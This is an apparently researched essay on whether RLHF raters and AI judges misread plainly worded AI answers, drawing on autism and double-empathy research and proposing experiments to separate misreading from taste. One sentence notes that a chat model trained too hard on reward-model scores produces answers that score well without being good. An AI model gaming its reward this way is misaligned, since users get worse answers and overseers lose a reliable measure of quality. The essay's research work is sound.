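# Do human raters misread AI systems that do not communicate in neurotypical ways?

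## Neurotypes, human ratings and what counts as misreading

Companies train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on the judgments of workers called raters, annotators or labellers. The company shows raters two answers to the same question, asks which is better, and adjusts the model towards the kind of answer the raters prefer. Their choices affect what the model's answers contain and how warm, confident, long and blunt they are.

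Research on autism gives a reason to ask whether raters misread AI systems. Many autistic people speak more literally and with fewer social courtesies than most people around them expect, and non-autistic listeners often mistake this for rudeness or indifference. Raters might make a similar mistake about an AI system's plainly worded answer, and training would then steer models away from a style that had nothing wrong with it. But a low rating can also come from the rater's taste, or from a sound judgement that a curt answer helps the reader less, and neither is a misreading. The comparison is only about wording and does not imply that AI systems are autistic or that autistic people resemble machines.

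### Neurotypes and the direct style

A neurotype is a broad pattern of thinking, sensing and communicating that a group of people share. The article *Listening with Humility* links the term to neurological structures and functions that affect how people interact with their environment, and reserves "neurotypical" for people within the population's average range. Autism is one neurotype, and many writers count attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as another. What counts as average depends on the population. *Fair foundations*, an article on neurodiversity research, calls it "a cultural moving target" because the profile that seemed normal among Viking raiders would look odd in present-day Canada.

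Neurotypical norms are the majority's expectations about conversation, such as making some small talk, hinting at a refusal instead of stating it, softening criticism and letting feeling show. People rarely write these rules down, which is part of why they are difficult for those who do not pick them up unaided. For *Social Skills Through an Autistic Lens*, Walsh, Linehan and Ryan (2025) held focus groups with 18 autistic adults aged 18 to 30. One participant, Sarah, spoke of "unwritten special rules that everyone has to follow", and another, Clara, compared the majority's social knowledge to a handbook received at birth. A third, Aria, thought that neurotypical people look for hidden meanings in autistic people's words, while autistic people look for directness in what neurotypical people say.

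The direct style is literal, explicit wording with few social courtesies and little display of feeling. Suppose a colleague stops at someone's desk with a draft and asks, "Do you want to read this?" The person at the desk says "No" and goes back to work. This is a true and complete answer to whether the person wants to read the draft, but the colleague meant the question as a request and expected either a yes or an excuse. The colleague leaves believing that the person is unwilling to help, though that person would have read the draft at once if asked to.

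In *Learning from the Experiences of Autistic Professionals Working in Health and Education*, an autistic professional described deciding that a conversation with a new colleague was over and walking away without a word, which colleagues took as rude. *Communication in Autistic Adults*, a review by de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), reports that autistic people often consider it polite to ask a speaker to confirm what they meant, while non-autistic people often hear the same questions as rude, dominant or a challenge to authority.

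Autistic people can take a hint. In *Stage 2 registered report*, Wilson and Bishop (2022) showed 102 autistic and 109 non-autistic adults 40 short videos in which a character answered a question indirectly. Asked whether he had heard what the police said, for example, one character replied that lots of trains had been going past, to mean that he hadn't. The autistic group was slightly less accurate and slightly less confident about what such replies meant. In an earlier study by the same researchers, autistic adults had been about six times as likely as others to choose "don't know" over the right answer. When the researchers removed that option, the same people mostly got those items right. This looked more like a preference for certainty than an inability, although the later study did not support the researchers' prediction that confidence would be affected much more than accuracy.

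Autistic people do not all communicate in the same way. De Marchena and colleagues cite long-term studies in which 35% to 46% of adults with a childhood diagnosis took the version of a standard assessment designed for people who do not yet speak in phrases. Most research, including the focus groups above, leaves such people out. Some autistic people are talkative and effusive, and many non-autistic people are blunt. The direct style is therefore a property of wording that is common, but not universal, among autistic people who speak or write fluently.

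### The double empathy problem

For decades psychologists attributed mishaps like the one at the desk to a deficit in the autistic person. The diagnostic manual that American psychiatrists use still requires "persistent deficits in social communication and social interaction across multiple contexts", as quoted in The Transmitter's *Double empathy, explained*. According to the leading theory, the deficit was in theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe, want or feel. *Mutual (Mis)understanding* (Williams, Wharton and Jagoe, 2021) recounts how research starting with Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues long treated an impaired theory of mind as a defining trait of autism. On that view, only the autistic person in a failed conversation has a problem, and the remedy is to teach them better social skills.

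Damian Milton, an autistic British sociologist, objected that understanding depends on both people. *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (Milton, 2012) defines the double empathy problem as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", one that grows "the wider the disjuncture in dispositional perceptions of the lifeworld". The lifeworld, a term from phenomenology, is the everyday world as a person lives in it and takes it for granted. Two people who experience the social world differently will therefore have trouble understanding each other, and the more their experiences differ, the more trouble they will have. Milton called the problem double because both people have it, and he located it in their interaction rather than in either person.

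Milton argued that the breakdown in understanding affects the two sides differently. Non-autistic people find it jarring because it is unusual for them, while autistic people meet it every day. Milton conceded that autistic people often lack insight into neurotypical perceptions, but held that neurotypical people lack insight into autistic minds just as much. Many autistic people may even have learned more about the majority than the majority has learned about them, since they have to get by in its world. Non-autistic people have no such need unless someone close to them is autistic. When they try to guess an autistic person's thoughts and motives, Milton wrote, the result is often "wildly inaccurate". Labelling the autistic person as faulty then restores their confidence in their own perceptions, and they have no reason to reconsider their guess.

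Williams and colleagues suggest how such misunderstandings arise. Speakers leave most things unsaid because they assume that certain facts are obvious to both parties and that the listener will find the same things relevant. Autistic and non-autistic people may differ in what they attend to and what they sense, so either can wrongly assume that something is obvious to the other. For instance, the person at the desk did not realize that "want" was meant as a request.

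Milton's paper was a sociological argument and reported no experiments, which came later. Its wording is also loose. Milton's later formulation, quoted in *The social self*, is broad enough to be hard to refute, since it describes a breakdown in mutual understanding "that can happen between any two people", but more probably between people of very different dispositions. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Double Empathy On Stage* (2026) reports that Milton, in a 2026 keynote, answered critics who had called the idea poorly conceptualised. He said that it came from sociology rather than psychological science, and agreed that it needed refining.

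The deficit view overlooked the possibility that people in the majority feel certain they have understood someone, are wrong, and have little chance to find out. This matters for AI ratings because a rater who picks one of two answers and moves on to the next pair also has little chance to discover a misreading.

### From a rater's choice to a model's manner

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses such choices to train a model. It starts with a language model that has learned only to continue text. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026), one such model continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then with unrelated scraps of web pages. Engineers first train the model on sample questions and answers until it replies in the form of an answer. OpenAI used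 about 10,000 examples to do this for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training procedure later models followed.

The model then writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater chooses between them, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some of Anthropic's early work used a scale with eight steps, because an even number prevents ties. Lambert notes that even there, the engineers reduced each judgement to which answer won before training on it. An answer can win without being correct, as long as the rater thinks it is better than the other one.

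From many thousands of these bits, engineers train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. They fit it with a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of winning. If A's reward is higher by 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. A difference of 2 gives about 88 wins, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

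Training uses the formula in reverse, starting from the raters' choices and finding the rewards that make those choices most probable. Each win for A raises the gap in proportion to how unexpected the win was, and each loss lowers it by the same rule. When the gap is 1, a win for A is unsurprising and raises the gap by 0.27, while a loss lowers it by 0.73. If A wins 73 times and loses 27 times, these changes cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1.

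In the last step, the chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving the chat model far from its starting point. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, so a chat model trained too hard on its scores produces answers that score well but are not good.

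Lambert regards this stage of training as largely a matter of style, and illustrates its effect with two replies to a person panicking about a presentation. The blunt one tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it, while the warmer one calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests a single practice run. Lambert writes that RLHF produces the "reliable, warm, and engaging answers we now expect". But the warmer reply also gives better advice, telling the person to pick the one or two points that the audience should remember, so a rater who preferred it might have been responding to the advice, the tone or both.

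### How much human rating remains in 2026

Preference labels no longer come only from people. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that they can also come from AI feedback or automatic task checks. An AI judge is a language model that compares answers in place of a human rater. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest documented large-scale version, a model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers. Anthropic still uses the method for Claude. An AI judge can also apply a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, item by item. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result directly, so the judgement doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

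The leading laboratories do not disclose how they divide the work among these sources. Lambert calls the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models "unknown", but describes how the division of work varies by task. Models now write most of the sample answers for the question-and-answer stage. For preferences, academic studies find that AI labels do about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, but people still have to create the benchmarks and correct answers. This is an informed estimate, since Lambert builds open models and sees the closed laboratories from outside. Published training recipes are consistent with it. NVIDIA has trained its Nemotron models on a mixture of feedback from language models and human preferences bought from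 the data company Scale AI. DeepSeek combined automatic checks with reward models for general preferences in the final round of training its R1 reasoning model.

Spending on human data suggests that human work has not become marginal. Lambert says a small contract for preference data costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* cites a Bloomberg report that Scale AI took in about $870 million in one year and expected $2 billion in 2025. This revenue covers all kinds of human-made training data, including expert solutions to hard problems, so it does not show how much was spent on ratings.

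The newer methods can still reflect human taste indirectly. A program that checks a sum gives curt and friendly solutions the same reward, so it has little direct effect on tone, but rubrics can have a large effect. One that Lambert reprints, for a request about museum exhibits, includes a criterion for "informative and engaging language that stimulates curiosity", so a direct answer with all the right facts could lose marks. AI judges also have biases. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but not very biased, while AI preference data is consistent but more biased. An AI judge's bias about tone would therefore recur across the whole dataset.

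### Misreading, dislike and justified preference

Suppose a student asks a chat model, "Twelve students answered my survey and nine prefer online lectures. Can I write that most students prefer them?" A direct answer might be, "No. Twelve students are too few to support a claim about all students. Survey a random sample of at least a hundred, or limit the claim to the twelve." A warm answer might be, "It's great that you're checking this before you submit! Sadly, no: twelve students are too few to support a claim about all students. You could survey a random sample of at least a hundred, or limit the claim to the twelve. Good luck with it!" Both answers give the same advice, unlike Lambert's pair.

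Three raters might each choose the warm answer for a different reason. Anna thinks the bare "No" means the model has dismissed the question, and concludes that its advice is less reliable. She has misread the answer, because the advice is identical in both. Misreading here means forming a wrong belief about an answer's content, reliability or intent. Ben understands both answers and trusts them equally but finds the direct one unpleasant, which is a dislike and not an error. Carla is concerned that a student who is a nervous beginner may close the window after a flat "No", before reaching the suggestion about limiting the claim. If nervous beginners do behave like that, the direct answer is less useful to them and Carla's preference is justified.

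Carla's reasoning can also favour the direct answer. The autistic adults interviewed for *Autistic Adults' Experiences Seeking and Receiving Support for Mental Health* asked health staff to be explicit and to avoid vague metaphor and hidden meaning, and one said that detailed, explicit information took "a lot of the mental load off". For a reader like that, the exclamation and the good wishes may be clutter. Whether a style makes an answer less useful depends on the reader, and a rater has to guess who that will be.

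The preference data doesn't record any of these reasons. Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers. Forty-six choose the warm answer, and the other 54 have no preference and split evenly. The warm answer wins 73 to 27, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1 in its favour. The gap is the same whether the 46 all reason like Anna, all like Ben or all like Carla. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the reward as representing "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using".

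A rater's choice alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers also need to ask what each answer advised and how likely it is to be right, then compare the replies with the facts. If Anna stops preferring the warm version once she learns that the advice is identical, her preference depended on a false belief. Ben's preference would stay the same after that correction. Carla's claim is about readers, so researchers can test it by giving each version to a group of students and seeing which group ends up with the sounder thesis. Real raters will seldom fit only one of these cases. Someone who finds an answer cold may doubt its accuracy for that reason, so a single judgement can involve both dislike and misreading. Raters can also misread in the warm answer's favour, by taking a friendly opening as evidence that the model has checked its facts.

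## Three answers and what each predicts

Raters might prefer the warm answer because neurotypical norms lead them to misread the direct one (the norms account), because they rely on shortcuts that people of every neurotype use (the shortcut account), or because warmth makes an answer better (the preference account). All three accounts predict that raters will choose the warm answer and that training will make the model warmer. They differ on whether the raters have made a mistake and whether an autistic rater would make it too.

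### The norms account

On the norms account, raters read a direct answer as cold or incompetent because it lacks the courtesies they expect from people, and training then removes the direct style. *Chat feels like the most exhausting neurotypical conversation*, a blog post siding with neurodivergent users, complains of reassurance that nobody asked for and traces it to the rating stage. The blogger argues that when people vote on pairs of answers, their votes make models "agreeable and socially conventional".

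Some accessibility researchers agree. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) write that alignment training "systematically penalizes expressions that deviate from neurotypical social conventions". They cite earlier work for this claim and did not measure raters' choices. In their experiment, they asked language models to rewrite Reddit sentences twice, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a neurotypical person addressing other neurotypical people. Most of the models produced nearly the same text both times. That could mean training has narrowed the range of voices the models can produce. But the researchers didn't compare any model before and after preference training, and some of the matching texts were only headings and descriptions of the task. The models were also small,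 with at most 20 billion parameters, so they may have been bad at following the instructions.

*Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence, though about an AI judge rather than human raters. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 300 two-line dialogues in which the second speaker was literal or blunt, and had autistic reviewers revise them. They then asked GPT-4o, in the role of "a communication expert", which speaker, if either, needed to improve. It picked the literal or blunt speaker in 69% of the dialogues with an indirect request, 76% of those with a figure of speech and 77% of those with a blunt remark. It almost never picked the other speaker. Some of its explanations treated a literal reply to a figure of speech as sarcasm or a deliberate joke. If the speaker had taken the phrase literally,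 as the researchers intended, these explanations were wrong about the speaker's intent, which is misreading rather than dislike.

But some of the replies were poor in other ways. One speaker asks, "Did you check if there are any tickets left?" and hears only "Yes, I checked", without learning whether any are left. Another mentions taking up photography and is told not to get their hopes up because their painting phase didn't last, which would not be encouraging even if worded politely. A judge with no prejudice about style could fault both replies for what they contain or leave out. When the researchers told GPT-4o that one speaker was autistic and asked for a neurodiversity-informed stance, the figures fell to 12%, 1% and 53%. The figure for bluntness fell least, perhaps because the remarks themselves were often discouraging.

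Designers may share the expectations that the norms account attributes to raters. In *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), people who build human-like AI often equated emotional responsiveness with being human, and one thought "robotic, monotonic advice" would make a bot seem less human. If people with this view write the raters' instructions, raters could penalise the direct style without misreading anything themselves. But the designers did not all want more warmth, and another participant found overly positive responses "unnatural".

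### The shortcut account

Raters often can't check an answer fully, so they judge by what they can see. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two results of this among the common errors in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and a fluent wrong answer can beat a right one. Neither has anything to do with neurotype. On the shortcut account, a direct answer loses because it is short or looks plain, and hurried autistic and non-autistic raters would mark it down in the same way.

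This account needs fewer assumptions, since everyone agrees that raters are busy. It also fits the fact that courtesies make answers longer. In the earlier example of the student's survey, the direct answer has 29 words and the warm one has 45, although both give the same advice. A rater who favours longer answers would choose the warm one regardless of its tone.

Real comparisons often have this flaw. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, people rated an AI-generated reply to a health query higher than a human one for empathy and comprehensibility. The AI's reply was also much longer and more elaborately structured, and the ratings differed most on how appropriate the length was. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether people were responding to how the reply communicated or to its length and structure.

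Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on and make up preferences on the spot from contextual cues. In two RLHF datasets, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was also biased in particular directions, so collecting more votes would not average it out. A rater with no opinion about two answers still has to choose, and length and tone are the easiest differences to see. The study shows that votes on harmfulness can be unstable, but not that style decides the unstable ones.

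### The preference account

Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto comes closest to the preference account in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), though he does not discuss neurotypes. He contrasts whether a medication dose is correct, which is a matter of fact, with whether a model should sound excited or neutral, for which he writes that there is "no objectively correct answer".

Coyne describes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgements to cases the designers don't have time for, give evidence about facts or about what a community prefers, or decide with some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public might. For style, Coyne mainly recommends extending the designers' judgements, because a company is entitled to decide how its own product talks, but adds that raters may know customers' tastes better than the designers do. On this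 view, a rater who picks the warm answer for a company that wants warmth has done the job correctly and hasn't misread anything, because the rater isn't estimating anything about the answer that could turn out false.

Warmth may also help people complete tasks. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) gave 312 people a city map and a chatbot that could guide them to an embassy. About half got a friendly version and the rest got a curt one. Both versions used GPT-4.1 and followed the same route. Users of the friendly version scored the conversation about 6 points higher on a satisfaction scale from 19 to 133, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. They also found the right building more often (76% compared with 62%). If the tone caused that difference, raters who prefer warmth are right to do so.

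The difference may not have come from tone, because the friendly chatbot also gave more help. The researchers had instructed it to repeat the directions patiently when someone got confused, and had instructed the curt one not to suggest any clarification. Another group, which got plain written directions and no chatbot, did best.

The satisfaction scores are more informative about misreading. Users never learned whether they had picked the right building, so they had little basis for rewarding the chatbot's guidance, and those who found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied than those who didn't. The two versions did not differ significantly on a separate question about whether the chatbot had helped users solve the task effectively. These users enjoyed the friendly conversation more without clearly believing that it had helped them more. That looks like taste rather than misreading,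 although a single question on a seven-point scale could miss a small difference in belief.

Coyne's own argument shows a limit of the preference account. A company's right to choose a tone doesn't excuse a rater who doubts an answer's accuracy because it sounds cold, as Anna does in the earlier example. Coyne therefore recommends rating each quality separately, because a single vote would mix them.

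### From autistic people to AI

The norms account depends on an analogy, which has five premises:

1. Non-autistic people often form wrong beliefs about autistic people's intentions or abilities because of how they communicate.
2. Wording alone can cause these wrong beliefs, without a voice or a face.
3. Some AI answers have similar wording.
4. Raters interpret an AI's wording as they would a person's.
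5. The resulting mistakes are frequent enough to change which answers win.

It would follow that preference training penalises the direct style partly because raters misread it.

Experiments on people can test the claims about autistic speakers and about wording. The claim that some AI answers are direct is easy to satisfy, because Derner and colleagues showed that a few lines of instructions will make a chatbot curt. But it fits poorly with the complaint in *Chat feels like the most exhausting neurotypical conversation* that chatbots are an exaggerated form of the majority. If that complaint is right, the finished chatbot resembles the neurotypical speaker in the analogy, and only the direct answers rejected during training resemble the autistic one.

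The weakest premise is that raters interpret an AI as they would a person. Derner and colleagues support it with Social Response Theory, which holds that people apply social norms to technology with human-like cues even when they know it is artificial. But raters may also expect a machine to be blunt and not mind when it is. Even if they apply the same norms, they may not be making the mistake listeners make about autistic people, because a model has no neurotype. Milton's double empathy problem is about two people who experience the social world differently. An autistic person's directness usually goes with lasting habits of attention and expectation, and a listener who takes it for hostility is wrong about that person. A chat model learned both direct and indirect styles from human text and later training, and can switch between them when its instructions change, so its curt answer doesn't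 reflect a lasting difference of outlook that a rater could misread.

The forum post *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that people understand others by simulating them and predicting what they would want. Forum users objected, citing Milton, that this works much less well when the other mind is very different. One suggested that an AI, having no human evolutionary history, would be in a more extreme version of the autistic person's position and would need explicit models of people where most people use intuition. Someone replied that AI systems had already become good at Go, language and art, which people once thought required human-like intuition, so intuitive social understanding might well come next.

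That debate is about whether an AI can understand people, but the objection also applies to a rater trying to understand an AI. Suppose a rater interprets a model's bare "No" by asking what they would mean by it themselves. A rater who talks that way only when irritated will infer irritation, while one who says "No" whenever the answer is no will infer nothing more. The blunt rater reads the model correctly, but only by luck, because the model is no more like a blunt person than a tactful one. The norms account can therefore explain misreadings by a mismatch between the model's wording and the rater's own habits, without assuming that the model has a neurotype.

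Directness is poor evidence that a person is incompetent, but an AI's style might be evidence of its quality. If most of the curt answers a rater has seen came from weak models, it is reasonable for the rater to doubt the next one, even if it is right. To distinguish prejudice from reasonable doubt, we need to know how style and accuracy are correlated in the answers that raters see.

Other researchers have applied the double empathy problem to how AI misjudges autistic people. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) found that ChatGPT treats autistic people as socially dependent, and proposes building Milton's idea into future models so that they deal better with autistic users. The claim that human raters misjudge AI is separate and needs its own evidence.

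### What the ratings would look like

An equation makes the disagreement precise:

rating = a + b·quality + c·style + d·(style × rater's neurotype)

Here quality means how correct and complete the content is. Style is 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a direct one. Neurotype is 1 for a non-autistic rater and 0 for an autistic one, which is crude but enough for this purpose. The baseline is a, and b is how much ratings rise with quality. If a rater scores a warm and a direct answer with the same content, the baseline and quality terms cancel out of the difference between the scores. That difference is the warmth premium, which equals c for autistic raters and c + d for non-autistic raters. If one group is stricter about everything, its warmth premium doesn't change, because strictness lowers both scores equally.

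Suppose both groups give the direct answer 5.0 out of 7. If autistic raters give the warm answer 5.1 and non-autistic raters give it 5.6, then c is 0.1 and d is 0.5. Neurotype then explains most of the premium, as the norms account predicts. If both groups instead give the warm answer 5.6, c is 0.6 and d is zero, which fits the shortcut account. That account also predicts that c will shrink towards zero once the two answers are equally long and sound equally confident.

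Ratings can't distinguish these cases if the raters' neurotypes weren't recorded. If 95% of raters were non-autistic, the average premium would be 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.575 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

The preference account is compatible with both patterns. If everyone benefits from a little encouragement, c is positive and d is zero. If autistic readers find encouragement distracting and other readers find it helpful, d is positive, and each group has correctly reported what suits it. A supporter of the account could also count warmth as part of quality, which removes c from the equation without changing any rater's vote. Because the account fits so many values of c and d, no set of ratings can refute it.

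Even the value of d is hard to interpret. Autistic people often have to learn the majority's expectations, as Milton argued, and an autistic rater who guesses what the company wants may apply those expectations faithfully. Then d would be close to zero even though neurotypical norms still shaped the ratings. Autistic and non-autistic people may also differ in how much they treat an AI as a person. The Transmitter's *A double dose of double empathy studies* describes research by Nathan Caruana and colleagues in which people who reported more autistic traits were more likely to see human qualities in things that are not human. Such raters might therefore respond more strongly to a chatbot's warmth, which would raise c, lower d and hide part of the effect that the norms account predicts.

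### A measure with a known right answer

To separate taste from error, researchers could write warm and direct versions of the same answers, half of them correct and half wrong, and ask raters how likely each is to be correct before asking which version they prefer. A second equation describes the replies:

judged accuracy = e + f·actual accuracy + g·style + h·(style × rater's neurotype)

g and h are defined as before. If autistic raters think that 60% of the direct answers and 70% of the warm ones are correct, g is 10 percentage points. Both versions are correct exactly half the time, so the 10-point gap is an error. If non-autistic raters show a gap of 25 points, h is 15. A supporter of the preference account can't explain these gaps as matters of taste, because raters were asked whether the answers were correct.

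| Account | c | d | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | near zero or negative | positive | near zero | positive |
| Shortcut | positive | zero | positive | zero |
| Preference | usually positive | any value | zero | zero |

More than one account could be partly right. An experimenter could test how much of the premium depends on raters misjudging accuracy by telling them which answers were correct and seeing how much of the premium remained.

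Nobody appears to have run such an experiment. Searches of preprints, PubMed and the wider web up to December 2026 found no study that varied both the style of an AI's answers and the neurotype of its raters. Derner and colleagues varied the style but recruited only neurotypical people, to exclude other influences. They therefore measured c + d, and neither c nor d can be calculated separately from their results. Rizvi and colleagues used a dataset whose nine annotators had completed a questionnaire on autistic traits, but they judged whether Reddit sentences were prejudiced against autistic people.

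Other studies vary something else. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) examines stereotypes in the advice that AI gives autistic users. Muniganti and colleagues (2026) trained a model to adjust its literalness, use of metaphor and emotional explicitness to a user's profile, and compared versions of it rather than groups of raters. *NeuroBridge* (2025) describes a training tool in which people practise talking with Autumn, an AI character who stands in for an autistic person. One participant objected that the feedback favoured Autumn and "takes agency away from me". An experiment could use direct answers from such a tool, but people who think of Autumn as autistic may make allowances that a rater would not make for an ordinary chatbot.

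The missing experiment would also need many participants. Derner and colleagues calculated that finding a style effect of 0.3 standard deviations takes 170 to 180 people for each version of the chatbot. Finding an equally large difference between the premiums of autistic and non-autistic raters would take about twice as many people in each of four groups, or some 1,400 in total, half of them autistic. By comparison, Wilson and Bishop's study of indirect replies had 102 autistic participants. Having every rater judge both styles would reduce the number considerably, because each person's two ratings could be compared directly. However, raters who saw both versions might guess that the experiment was about tone.

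## Whether misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people runs both ways

The norms account assumes that non-autistic listeners often misread autistic speakers, and predicts that autistic raters would not share the majority's mistakes about direct answers. Supporters usually cite Milton's double empathy problem for both points, but it combines three claims that need separate evidence: that non-autistic people misread autistic people, that autistic people misread non-autistic people, and that two people of the same neurotype understand each other better than a mixed pair does.

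Testing all these explanations requires autistic and non-autistic judges, with each group judging people from both groups. If a mismatch of neurotypes causes misunderstanding, each group should judge its own members most accurately. If autistic people are harder for everyone to read, autistic judges should also read them less accurately than they read non-autistic people. Most experiments have used only non-autistic judges, so their results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

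### Guessing what someone feels

*How easy is it to read the minds of people with autism* (Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues, 2016) used secretly filmed reactions of 40 boys and young men, half of them autistic, to a researcher who greeted them in one of four ways: complimenting them, telling a joke, describing a day full of mishaps, or keeping them waiting while sending text messages. Non-autistic viewers then watched silent clips, about seven seconds long on average, and guessed which greeting each person had received. Because each clip had a right answer, the experiment tested misreading rather than liking.

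Viewers guessed right less often for the autistic people, except when the greeting was a joke. Other viewers rated the two groups as equally expressive for three of the four greetings, and a third set of viewers described the two groups' reactions in different words. The autistic people were reacting visibly, but in ways that the viewers were worse at interpreting. All the viewers were non-autistic, so the experiment tested only one direction of misunderstanding.

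Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019), in *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, showed the same clips to 31 new non-autistic viewers, who rated each person on nine qualities, including likeability, trustworthiness and intelligence. The autistic people got lower ratings overall. The researchers then compared each person's ratings with how often the earlier viewers had correctly guessed which greeting that person received. They left out the waiting clips, which were unusually easy to identify and made everyone look disagreeable. Among the 30 people in the remaining clips, those who were easier to read got better ratings, with a correlation of 0.58 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.63 for a second group of 30 viewers, who knew which greeting each person had received.

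The correlations shrank to 0.45 and 0.52 when the researchers took diagnosis into account, so even among people of the same neurotype, those who were harder to read tended to get lower ratings. Viewers may like people they can understand, or distrust people who are hard to read. They may also make less effort to understand people they dislike, or unusual behaviour may both confuse viewers and put them off. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The results suggest that when people rate AI systems, misreading like Anna's and dislike like Ben's, in the earlier example of the student's survey, may often occur together.

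Viewers of the waiting clips who did not know that the person had been kept waiting rated autistic and non-autistic people equally badly, while viewers who did know rated the non-autistic people higher. Knowing the circumstances seems to have helped viewers excuse a sour expression, but only when the person expressed annoyance in a way they expected.

*Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024) gave 81 adults from the general population more information than a seven-second silent clip would, showing them clips of people describing events from their own lives. While watching, the viewers continuously rated how strong the narrator's emotions were, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the narrator's own. For happy stories, the average correlation was 0.87 with non-autistic narrators and 0.78 with autistic ones, and for sad stories it was 0.91 and 0.86. There was no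 significant difference for anger, fear or neutral stories.

These viewers followed the autistic narrators' feelings fairly well, though slightly less closely than the non-autistic narrators'. They also reported stronger bodily sensations while watching the autistic narrators, especially during stories of anger and fear, so they were not indifferent to them. But the study included only two autistic and two non-autistic narrators, so these differences may come from those four individuals. The experiment again tested only one direction. The researchers also predicted that viewers with more autistic traits would do relatively better with autistic narrators, but the results did not support this.

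### Judges from both groups

For decades psychologists have used short films of moving triangles, in which one triangle might tease or surprise the other, to test people's ability to infer mental states. Autistic people tend to do worse at describing these interactions. Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) point out in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* that non-autistic experimenters had made the films. An autistic person's low score could therefore reflect unfamiliarity with how non-autistic people depict teasing.

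Edey and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Takes Two*, removed this flaw by having autistic and non-autistic adults make the animations themselves. Participants moved triangles to act out coaxing, mocking, seducing and surprising, and both groups then tried to identify what each animation represented. Non-autistic adults were less accurate with autistic people's animations than with non-autistic people's. Later accounts of the autistic judges' results differ. Alkhaldi and colleagues write that autistic judges also did better with non-autistic people's animations, while Cheang and colleagues and Schuster and colleagues report that they did equally well with both. Autistic people had no advantage in reading other autistic people in either account.

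Schuster and colleagues registered their predictions, then repeated the experiment with 49 adults in the UK and 48 in Japan, about half of them autistic in each country. The table shows the British participants' accuracy scores for animations of mental states. The researchers report two of the four scores, and the other two were calculated from the differences they report.

| Judges | Non-autistic people's animations | Autistic people's animations |
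|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic | 22.6 | 15.5 |
| Autistic | 14.3 | 10.2 |

The two groups were about equally accurate with each other's animations (15.5 and 14.3), which fits the idea that misunderstanding runs both ways. But the autistic judges scored lowest on autistic people's animations, where they should have done best if a mismatch between the groups were the whole explanation.

The numbers are uncertain because each group had only about 25 people. Non-autistic judges scored 7.1 points lower with autistic people's animations than with non-autistic people's, and autistic judges scored 4.1 points lower. If autistic people's animations were equally hard for everybody, the two drops would be the same, whereas a mismatch between the groups would make the non-autistic judges' drop larger. The drops differ by 3 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 10, which is compatible with a real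 mismatch and with none.

Two other results limit what can be learned from the triangles about understanding minds. The British non-autistic judges also did worse with autistic people's animations of plain actions such as following and searching, so part of their difficulty may have been with the way the triangles moved. In Japan, non-autistic judges were as accurate with autistic people's animations as with non-autistic people's, so a result from British judges may not hold for raters elsewhere. The researchers suggest that Japanese people may express mental states less through body movement, and that the test may not transfer well between cultures.

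### Passing a story along a chain

In all these experiments, one person judged a recording of another. Diffusion chain experiments instead put people in the same room for a controlled version of the children's game Telephone. A researcher tells a story to one participant, who retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and so on. The researchers count how many of the original details each person passes on. They compare chains of autistic people, chains of non-autistic people and chains that alternate between the two to see whether information is lost more quickly when neurotypes differ.

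In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020) had nine chains of eight people pass a story from person to person. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic and three were mixed. The autistic chains kept details as well as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost them significantly faster. People in mixed chains also found their conversations less enjoyable, easy and friendly. This was the most direct evidence for Milton's thesis, because if the problem were a deficit in autistic people, the all-autistic chains should have done worst.

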